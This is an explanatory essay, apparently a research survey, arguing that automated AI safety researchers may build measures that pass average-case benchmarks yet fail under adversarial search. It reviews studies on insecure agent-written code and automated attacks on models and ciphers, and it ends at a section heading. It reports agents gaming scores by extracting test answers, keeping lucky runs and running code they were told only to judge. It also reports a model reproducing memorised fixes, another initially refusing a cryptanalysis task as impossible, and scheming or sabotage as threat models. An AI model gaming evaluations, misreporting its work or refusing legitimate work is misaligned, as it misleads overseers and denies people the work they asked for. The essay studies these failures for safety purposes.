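# Plausible but fragile safety work from automated AI researchers

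## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In automated safety research, AI agents do the work of AI safety researchers. They think of ways to keep AI systems from doing harm, test these ideas in experiments and write up the results. An automated researcher is one such agent, or a team of them, working with little human help. It produces safety measures, meaning any training method, filter, monitor or test intended to keep an AI system from doing harm.

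Automated researchers are attractive because they could supply labor that alignment research lacks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built a team of AI agents to do some of this work.

The worry is that an agent given safety research may, without intending to, produce safety measures that pass ordinary tests but break when something searches for their weak points. This could happen because the agent may be very good at raising a test score but much worse at asking how someone could make its own measure fail.

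### One working cycle

A developer whose small chat model answers too many harmful requests might ask a team of agents to make it refuse them, even when a user wraps the request in a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave almost exactly this task to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the chat model. Jailbreaks were one of ten failures they gave the agents.

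Before the first cycle, four "librarian" agents compile a survey of earlier methods. Five researcher agents then work in parallel. At the start of each cycle, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods. It writes up its top choice as a short paper that gives the motivation, data and training settings but no results. The system freezes that text so the agent cannot later change the explanation to fit the outcome. A monitor, also a Claude model, reads the code and rejects shortcuts such as training on test data. The agent then trains the chat model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor and sends it to a separate program for scoring. The score and code go up on a forum that the other agents can read. The agent then starts again in a fresh session, keeping only a memory file of what it has tried. The cycles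 continue until 48 hours have passed or the scores stop rising.

Hill-climbing means trying many variants and keeping whichever raises a score, so it requires a problem whose solutions can be scored. Wen and colleagues call a research problem outcome-gradable if a program can do this scoring automatically. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls work of this sort "number-go-up" and contrasts it with research that people can judge only by thinking about it. For the chat model, the score comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for grading the answers. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but never saw the prompts. The study also used a held-out test, one that the researcher never sees while developing a method, and the agents' instructions did not mention it.

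The cycle can be looser than this. Wen and colleagues prescribed no order of steps after finding during development that a fixed workflow did worse than none. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, the choice of score matters a great deal, because agents that optimize it have little reason to work on anything it doesn't measure.

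Chen and colleagues' agents produced training methods. The same cycle could produce a filter that blocks harmful prompts before they reach the chat model, or a monitor that reads the model's answers, provided someone can score the result. Chen and colleagues suggest having agents work on monitoring protocols next. *ReSI* (2026) describes a variant that starts from a target model's known vulnerabilities and runs automated experiments to find safety training tailored to them.

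### Making things work and making them fail

The agents may lack a habit known in computer security as the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening an ant farm kit with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to send in with an address. The friend was surprised that a company would mail live ants to a customer, while Schneier noticed that it would mail them to anyone he named. In another of his examples, a student collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving her last name, and asked who else could take a car that way.

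The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone or something could make a system fail, and of distrusting the assumptions on which its safety rests. Schneier contrasts it with good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make things work. He speculates that this habit is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking.

Several readers objected under the essay that good engineers study failure all the time. A structural engineer, for example, may well choose a bolt that snaps before an expensive casting does. The best reply in the thread was that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as floods, lightning and excess load, while security people study failures that somebody has caused deliberately. The same commenter granted that accidents are often far more likely. Schneier makes the same distinction in his *Foreword to Security Engineering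 by Ross Anderson*. He uses "Murphy's computer" for the random faults a reliable program has to survive, and "Satan's computer" for the opponent a secure program has to survive, who repeatedly picks the worst fault at the worst moment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. His November 2017 essay for MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, uses a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional to distinguish two ways of thinking about security. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset is the deeper skill of guarding against mistakes in one's own reasoning, chiefly by reducing the number of assumptions that safety depends on.

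The dialogue's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the file, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer has to be able to decrypt the file to check a login, and a thief may be able to trick it into doing so. Adding more hidden keys helps less than one would hope, because someone who has found a way to read the first two can probably read the rest of the disk the same way. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. At login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who reads the whole file still has nothing that the login screen will accept.

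Hashing removes the need to assume that nobody can read the file. It does not make the system perfectly safe, and Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defense. He admits that the split into two skills is his own, and the philanthropist character he writes keeps suggesting that the difference is only one of degree. She may be right, but it hardly matters for automated research, because either way a defense built from a list of imagined attacks covers only those attacks.

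For the chat model, ordinary paranoia would mean collecting every known jailbreak and training the model to refuse each one. This assumes that the next jailbreak will resemble the old ones. The nearest thing to a hash might be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data, so that a successful jailbreak would reveal little of use. This approach also makes assumptions, but it doesn't assume that new jailbreaks will resemble old ones.

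### Average case and worst case

Suppose the agents finish, and their chat model now refuses nearly every harmful prompt in the benchmarks and does about as well on the held-out test. Both results come from average-case tests, which score a system on a fixed or random sample of inputs and report the typical result. The developer then puts the model on the internet. The number of possible prompts is enormous, and one kind of phrasing still gets a harmful answer. A user finds it after some days of trying and shares it with others.

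The benchmark figure was correct when the agents reported it and still is, but it no longer shows how often the model will do harm, because people who want harmful answers have stopped writing prompts like those in the sample and now all use the phrasing that works. The developer needed the model to meet a worst-case requirement, which a system must satisfy on every input that someone or something might find.

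Any search toward the cases where a measure fails is optimization pressure. The user who kept trying was one source of it. An attack is adaptive when the searcher knows the defense and designs or adjusts the attack to suit it. The pressure can also come from a training process or an AI model pursuing a goal, either of which can push a system toward states its designers never imagined. Yudkowsky has his security professional say that the optimization matters more than the adversary. A system's bad inputs may be so rare that random use would not turn one up before the end of the universe, but a search that exploits knowledge of the system may still find one.

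Arbital's *AI safety mindset* contrasts a bridge engineer, who looks through possible designs until one stands up, with a security engineer, who needs a design that will withstand every attack within the opponents' reach. The security engineer's task is harder, and success is also harder to confirm, because a run of failed attacks is only probabilistic evidence that the design meets this standard. Similarly, according to Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, training for average-case performance can leave the chance of rare, very harmful events more or less uncontrolled, and the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly for them.

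A held-out test guards against methods that work only on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for, but it does not close this gap, because its prompts are still a sample that nobody chose by probing the finished model. Chen and colleagues' scoring rule goes somewhat further. A method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero, so on the jailbreak task the agents had to improve against each of three styles of disguise. Within each benchmark, however, the score is still an average.

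### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the worry comes to five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI agents outpace people at empirical engineering, that is, at building methods, running experiments and improving a measured result.
2. The same agents lag at worst-case thinking.
3. Average-case scores decide which of the agents' methods survive.
4. The surviving measures will face optimization pressure.
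5. Review does not catch the weakness first.
6. So people come to rely on fragile measures.

The claim about engineering speed (premise 1) explains why anyone would hand over the work. It would be false if the agents' improvements disappeared on other models and data, or if people with the same tools could make the same improvements as quickly and cheaply. The human researchers in Chen and colleagues' comparison could not revise their ideas after submitting them, so it doesn't establish how large the agents' lead is. Still, being able to revise hundreds of times at low cost is a large part of what outpacing means here.

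Experiments could test premise 2, that agents lag at worst-case thinking. It would be false if agents told to attack a measure found its weak points about as well as human specialists do. Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats security mindset as a talent separate from both general intelligence and programming ability. But his evidence is the poor security of software that bright people wrote, and AI agents may have different strengths. An agent might also have the skill and not use it. Arbital describes designers whose minds avoid thoughts that would defeat their own scheme. If an agent could break its own chat model but its score never rewarded trying, its work would be much the same as that of an agent that couldn't.

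That makes the selection of methods by average-case scores (premise 3) the most important part of the argument, and also the part that developers can most easily change. They could run an adaptive attack against every candidate method and rank the methods by the worst result the attack finds. *ReSI* goes part of the way by starting from weaknesses, but it uses a fixed rule to decide which updates to accept. Chen and colleagues tested their winning methods with Petri, an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations, but in their main experiments the agents worked to raise scores on static benchmarks.

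Many settings lack optimization pressure (premise 4). In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris separates situations in which something is optimizing against you from those in which bad outcomes happen at some rate. When something is optimizing against you, one failure within its reach is enough to defeat you. Otherwise, the average failure rate is the right thing to measure. Even Yudkowsky's follow-up accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that is offline, handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone. A chat model that a dozen trusted employees use to draft memos may come close to meeting those conditions, but one that is open to the public does not.

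Premise 5, on review, would fail if reviewers regularly broke fragile measures before anyone depended on them. Cryptographers already rely on this kind of review, trusting a cipher only after outsiders have spent years attacking it, and Arbital recommends outside scrutiny for safety proposals too. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that reviewers will catch the errors in automated work.

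The conclusion also requires an unlisted premise, that people treat a passed test as a reason to rely on the measure. A developer could accept all five listed premises and still treat the chat model's refusals as one safeguard among several. That would help, unless the same trick defeated every safeguard, as happened with the seven hidden keys.

### Sabotage, visible failure and honest error

Automated safety research can also fail in other ways that call for different remedies. An agent might be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden goal. It could then sabotage the research by planting the chat model's weakness or withholding a better method it had found. Carlsmith also treats scheming separately from the difficulty of evaluating work by agents that are not scheming. Or the agents and their human colleagues might look for a solution and not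 find one. That is bad, but everybody knows about it, and the developer can wait or try something else.

The worry about fragile measures is part of the evaluation problem. It assumes that the agents are not scheming and that the result looks like success. The damage grows if the result feeds into an overall safety assessment, which combines many studies to judge how likely a model is to be safe. Cheating on the score differs from scheming, since an agent can game a benchmark without a hidden long-term goal. It also differs from fragility, since an agent that follows every rule and reports every number correctly can still produce a chat model that refuses every request in the benchmark but complies with a phrasing nobody tried.

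In a comment on an online discussion of handing alignment research to AI, Wei Dai suggests that honest error of this kind may be the more serious problem. When an AI is not really trying, or cares more about appearing to succeed, the signs show up even on easy tasks, where people can notice them. When it tries hard but is not good enough at the difficult parts, it produces solutions that look right to people and to itself. Dai offers this as a possibility and gives no data.

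## Whether AI agents build better than they defend

The argument begins with the claims that AI agents outpace people at empirical engineering and that they lag at worst-case thinking. Software is a good place to test both claims, because separate automated tests can check whether the same piece of code works and whether an attacker could abuse it.

### One piece of code, two sets of tests

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests the security of vibe-coded software. Vibe coding means telling an AI agent in ordinary language what a program should do and leaving it to write the code. Each of the 186 tasks comes from an open-source project whose programmers once wrote a feature with a security hole and later fixed the hole.

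Zhao and colleagues use an automated pipeline to turn this history into a task. The pipeline takes the code from just before the fix, deletes the feature, and writes a request to build it again. The project's existing tests check that the new feature works. The tests that the programmers added with their fix, which the agent doesn't see, check that it is secure. A task enters the benchmark only if the original flawed code passes the existing tests but fails the security tests, and the repaired code passes both.

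One task is to write a method that copies a code repository. Any version that copies repositories correctly passes the functional tests. To pass the security tests as well, the method has to check for unsafe options before copying.

The agent that most often produced working features was SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit and run code, with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as the model. Its solution worked in 57% of the tasks and both worked and was secure in 11.8% of them, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. The average secure rate across all 12 combinations of model and agent software was below 10%.

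Warning the agents helped very little. Zhao and colleagues tried asking the agent to identify which category of weakness the task was likely to produce, and also tried naming the right category. These hints raised the secure rate by about 3 percentage points and lowered the functional rate by as much as 7. The researchers suspect that an agent busy with security checks gives less attention to the feature.

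Other work has found the same trade-off. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a fix that blocked dangerous characters in a web request but also stopped users from listing more than one preferred language. Willison (2026) relays a game developer's story that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when asked to apply the fixes from a security review, disabled the insecure features. A chat model that refuses every request would likewise be safe but useless, so a fair test of defensive skill has to score function and security together, as SusVibes does.

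SusVibes shows that an agent's ability to make code work is a poor guide to whether the code is safe. It can't show that agents are worse than people at writing safe code, because the programmers who originally wrote these features got every task wrong the first time and would score zero on security.

### Newer models on the same tasks

Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* introduced a public leaderboard of new models tested on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. Endor Labs sells software security products, so it has an interest in finding insecure code, but the tests come from the original projects.

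The company changed two of the rules. It tells each agent to follow security best practices but not that the task involves a known flaw, and it gives no credit for a fix that the agent looked up or remembered. Compagna (2026, *Claude Fable 5*) confirmed cheating on 38 of the 200 tasks in the June 2026 run of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In 33 of them, the model had reproduced a published fix from its training data.

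The table shows six of the runs. The last column is the secure rate divided by the functional rate, which is the chance that a working solution is also secure.

| Date (2026) | Model and agent software | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| March | GPT-5.4, Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
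| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Cursor | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The gap is still large, but it is closing quickly. In March, fewer than one in ten of Opus 4.6's working solutions were secure. By September, the figure for the two best models was above four in ten. Memorization does not explain the improvement, since *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) found no confirmed cheating by Astra. The software around the model also matters. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026), Fable 5's security score rose 10 points within a week when it was run in Cursor instead of Claude Code.

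Even so, more than half of the best agent's working solutions still had the vulnerability. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, counts 156 solutions by Fable 5.1 that passed every function test, of which 67 were secure. In his example from the Vyper compiler, the code has to copy an array's contents before it records the array's new length. If a programmer swaps those two lines, every function test in the project still passes, but the program can write outside the array.

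Fable 5.1 got that one right, and it also closed a security hole in another task. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the agent read the project's code for serving files, noticed that files served this way skipped the login check, and put the log behind a page that requires a login. Nobody had told it about the hole, and no other combination on the leaderboard had closed it. So the strongest agents do sometimes check how their own work could go wrong, at least after a general instruction to be careful.

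### Agents told to attack

The results look very different when agents have to break something. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) asked agents to defeat published defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defenses written as exercises but only 37% of the real ones, so attacking real research code was still hard for agents at that time.

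A year later, agents were inventing attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of 33 existing algorithms for attacking language models, a program that scored new ones, and an instruction to keep improving. This is the research loop from the chat-model example, except that the score rewarded breaking the model. Against a model that OpenAI built to filter unsafe messages, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against a large model that Meta had trained to resist such attacks, new algorithms succeeded every time, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after automated tuning. The agents had developed the algorithms for that test on smaller, unrelated models.

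This is good evidence for the claim about engineering speed. People had published those 33 algorithms over several years, and the agents beat all of them in runs of about a hundred experiments. But the agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods. When the researchers took away all but one of the existing algorithms, the agents did far worse, even with internet access. "Outpace" is therefore accurate for this kind of work if the agents have existing algorithms to start from and a score to improve.

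*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, tested a skill closer to ordinary hacking. Agents received 898 known flaws in real software, each with an input that triggers the flaw, and had to produce a working attack. To succeed, an agent had to retrieve a secret that only a real break-in could reach. With standard defenses switched off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. A newsletter post by kenhuangus says that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on about a third of the whole set.

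The most striking cases are in cryptography, because human experts had already searched for weaknesses there for years. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, lightly guided by a researcher who didn't specialize in the area, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38. As in *Claudini*, the methods were mostly old. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and doesn't need fundamentally new mathematics.

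HAWK was only a candidate, and nobody depended on it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5, 2026 are more serious because they affect some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies found these mathematical weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Even so, both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't yet tell how much direction the models needed.

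Agents have now found a case, missed by specialists, in which a respected cipher fails. Finding such a case requires worst-case thinking, so agents don't always lag at it.

### Being asked, and knowing when it has worked

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) contrasts models' tendency to write insecure code with their growing ability to find unknown flaws in code that experts have already searched. Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measure success. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are only 17% of the ExploitGym tasks, a lower rate than Fable 5.1's 37.4% on SusVibes. These rates are not directly comparable because the tasks are too different. ExploitGym gives the agent the flaw's location, whereas an agent writing a new feature has to anticipate a flaw that does not exist yet.

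Scoring probably doesn't explain all of this, though. Another possible explanation is that agents find flaws when they are told to attack and can see whether the attack worked, but seldom look for flaws in their own designs unless asked.

Some of the evidence that agents build better than they defend comes from their own code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) finds that models can identify vulnerabilities in programs they have just written. In some cases, the model delivered code containing its own comment warning that the code was highly insecure. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards code for running and satisfying the literal request, which usually doesn't mention security.

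Agents do seem to show more of their security skill when asked directly to look for flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real code changes that had introduced or failed to remove a security flaw in software such as Firefox. They asked eight models to review the changes without telling them what the flaws were. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and four of the eight found about three quarters. When models of roughly the same generation write code, they leave a security flaw in more than half of their working solutions. Reviewing is easier in one respect, because the list of changed lines shows where to look, but a difference this large still suggests that agents know much more about security than they apply when writing code.

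Knowing whether an attack has worked seems to matter too. In 68% of the cases where the reviewing models in Yang and colleagues' study missed a flaw, the model had raised a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. A reviewer that had to produce a working attack would have discovered its mistake when the attack failed.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a similar pattern with smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Agents did best at stealing the funds, with a top score of 71%. They did worse at listing a contract's flaws, and sometimes stopped after finding one. OpenAI notes that an agent trying to steal funds has an explicit objective and can keep going until the account is empty. An agent listing flaws has no comparable way to tell when it has finished.

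However, the stealing tasks were a curated subset, and the result did not hold up on fresh cases. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed a theft in 110 attempts. Profit is a clear goal, which keeps an agent working but doesn't give it skills it lacks. The setup was also harder than in the earlier tasks, since agents had to gather live data and prepare the attack without hints, and the models date from February 2026 or earlier.

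A perfect signal is not always necessary. Alongside HAWK, Anthropic had Mythos Preview look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found one in about a week. The attack takes far too many steps for anyone to run in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. The model did need pushing. At first it would not work on the problem, on the grounds that finding a better attack on such a well-studied cipher was impossible, and the researcher had to tell it several times to look for hard, original results. An agent that gives up this easily on somebody else's cipher may well be too quick to conclude that its own safety measure has no weak point.

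### Judging one's own work

An agent may also be a worse critic of its own work than of other people's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same actions and pieces of code either in a fresh conversation, where the user supplied them, or after they had appeared in the model's own earlier output.

The models rated work more leniently when it appeared to be their own. On a set of programming tasks, ratings made in a fresh conversation distinguished working code from broken code almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply, and the ratings rose mostly for incorrect code. In one security test, a model was five times as likely to approve dangerous code when the code appeared to be its own. Giving models more room to reason did not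 reliably reduce this bias.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias arose when the code appeared in the model's own earlier turns, so a developer can avoid much of it by having a fresh session review the work. The agents in Chen and colleagues' jailbreak study already start each cycle in a fresh session. That would help if the new session were asked to criticize the last method, but it is asked to find a method with a higher score. Khullar and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the bias may have changed since.

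The failure of hints in SusVibes is the hardest result for this explanation to account for. If agents have the skill and only lack the prompt, naming the exact category of weakness should have helped more than it did. The published results fit two possibilities. A hint may tell the agent what to look for without giving it any way to check that it has dealt with the problem. Or Claude 4 Sonnet may not have been good enough, and the newer models' better scores may come from real gains in skill.

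### An experiment that could tell these apart

A researcher could give one agent a set of SusVibes-style tasks, using flaws discovered after the model's training so that it can't remember the fixes. Every version of the experiment would allow the same total computing budget and end with the same hidden tests for function and security. The versions would differ only in what happens after the agent has a working draft:

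- The agent spends the remaining budget improving its code however it likes.
- The agent gets an instruction to make the code secure.
- The agent gets an instruction to break the code and then repair it, with no way to confirm a break.
- The agent gets the same instruction to break and repair, plus a program that confirms whether an attack has succeeded.
- A fresh session, with no sign of who wrote the code, does the breaking with the same confirming program and passes its findings back.

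If the instruction to attack is the main factor, security should rise sharply when "make it secure" changes to "break it". If the signal is the main factor, security should rise sharply when the agents get the confirming program. A further improvement in the fresh session would suggest that agents have trouble judging their own work. If security stays low throughout, the agents lack the skill, and better instructions won't help.

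The version that lets the agent work as it likes would also give the most direct evidence of whether it habitually tests its own code, because the researcher could count from the logs how often it tried to break that code without being asked. To make the results relevant to automated safety research, the researcher would then need to repeat the experiment with jailbreak defenses instead of web features, and have human specialists attack the same defenses for comparison.

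### Whether security mindset is a separate talent

The claim that agents build better than they defend is appealing partly because Schneier and Yudkowsky describe security mindset as a rare and separate talent. They support this with anecdotes, and neither measured the trait or showed that it varies independently of general skill. Clever people may write insecure software because their employers pay for features, which would mean they lack incentives rather than talent.

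The leaderboard has a little data on this question, at least for AI. In March, Opus 4.6 built working features far more often than GPT-5.4 did but produced fewer than half as many secure ones, which makes building and securing look like separate abilities. Over the following months, though, both improved together. Compagna reports that the functional and secure rates each rose by about 14 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Haynes observes that two companies' best models ended up within 1.4 points of each other in the share of working solutions that were secure, and takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the problem and not in one model. If so, agents may be improving at a hard task from a low starting point rather than lacking a special talent.

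People are not especially good at security either. Human programmers wrote every SusVibes flaw, and human reviewers let through every flaw in Yang and colleagues' collection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* cites a study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but believed their code was more secure.

The second premise is therefore too broad. Agents are worse at defending than at building, even after a general instruction to be careful. No result here shows that they are worse at defense than human specialists, and in parts of cryptography they are better. The argument about fragile safety measures needs only the narrower claim, because agents' defensive skills don't protect anyone if the agents don't use them.

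### From web code to safety research

SusVibes consists of features for Python projects, so its results may overstate or understate how well agents would build safety measures for a chat model. Many software flaws belong to types that security experts have catalogued for decades, and a few lines of code can often fix them completely. A jailbreak defense may fail in a way that no catalog lists, and a trained model has no line of code that someone could correct to fix it. An agent that overlooks well-known weaknesses in web code seems unlikely to do better with unknown ones in a new kind of defense.

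On the other hand, an agent asked to build a jailbreak defense may think about attackers more than a web programmer would, because its task is about preventing misuse, while an ordinary feature request doesn't mention security. Telling an agent to follow best practices, as Endor Labs did, is only a weak substitute for that focus. Safety researchers can also get a clear success signal fairly easily, since a program can often check whether a model gave the harmful answer.

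The evidence on attack applies much more directly, because *Claudini* attacked real safety measures on real language models. Its algorithms require access to the target model's inner workings, which rules out most commercial chatbots. They can still be used on models like Phi-4-mini, which Chen and colleagues' agents were defending, because anyone can download the weights. Someone who wants to break a safety measure on such a model can also use an agent, which will have a clear goal and a score to improve.

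## What automated researchers produce when given a safety score

The coding agents in SusVibes only had to build a feature. In three sets of experiments from 2026, researchers instead gave agents alignment problems and a score to raise. The agents raised the scores, in some cases nearly to the maximum. A method is fragile to the extent that its gain disappears under a test the agents were not working toward, and the researchers ran quite a few such tests.

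### A strong student and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with only a less capable one to teach it. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. In the experiment, the teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. It learned from the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong.

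The score is called performance gap recovered. Burns and colleagues defined it in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so it gets 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

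Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, those scores correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing.

The contest between people and agents was uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set part of the search.

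The researchers tried two of the methods on math and coding tasks to find out whether the methods depended on the chat data. They could tune settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which are much worse for code than for math.

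A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have had a production trial. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking the larger model and suspect that they failed to get a usable signal from it. A single null result under those conditions is weak evidence about whether such methods can work at scale.

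### Tricks that passed the shifted test

The agents also raised the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted and that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some agents found patterns in the data that gave away the right answer. Others tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest, worked out test answers from the scoring server's responses, or ran code to see whether it was correct when the task was to judge it without running it. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as tight as about ten in several hundred hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries.

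The data patterns matter most for the argument about fragility because the usual safeguard did not catch them. Researchers often check for this kind of shortcut by testing on shifted data, meaning examples that differ systematically from the training examples. Wen and colleagues did this with competition math problems from a different source and coding problems harder than those in the training set. Methods that relied on patterns in the data kept their high scores on both tests.

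A test on shifted data exposes a shortcut only if the shift breaks the regularity that the shortcut uses, and a researcher who doesn't know about the shortcut can't choose the shift to do that. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, which can easily stay true for problems from another source. Another worked out how to group coding solutions by the model that wrote them, and which groups tended to be correct. Using harder problems doesn't remove that pattern if the same models wrote the solutions.

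The math trick would be a bad way to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors, though the score doesn't reveal this. It ignores the supervisor and marks as correct whatever answer the strong model gives most often. If the strong model gave the same wrong answer every time, the method would accept it even if the supervisor objected.

Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and then testing the results on entirely new ones. The next study did a version of this.

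### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran the research loop from the chat-model example on ten separate problems. Each problem has three to five benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

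A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. Raising the weakest share from 10% to 20% lifts the geometric mean to 50%, so an agent does best by working on whatever its method handles worst.

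The table gives the best result for each failure, along with the size of the larger model on which the researchers later tried a leading method.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | 2× |
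| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
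| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to the larger models and mostly to Petri, a test in which one Claude model invents a scenario and converses with the trained model for up to five turns. A Claude judge then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

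Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to use new material but test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents could see, so the held-out benchmarks were only partly independent. The deception test, for example, covers only lying under pressure, and a fix for that may do nothing to stop a model from lying when told to. This is a sensible way to find out whether a fix generalizes, but someone who wants a model to lie can use any mechanism that still works.

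The capability checks were also fairly loose. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods reduced instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking winner, which had the highest score in the table, lost 10 points in arithmetic. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues dropped "reliably" from the title and changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

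### The comparison with human researchers

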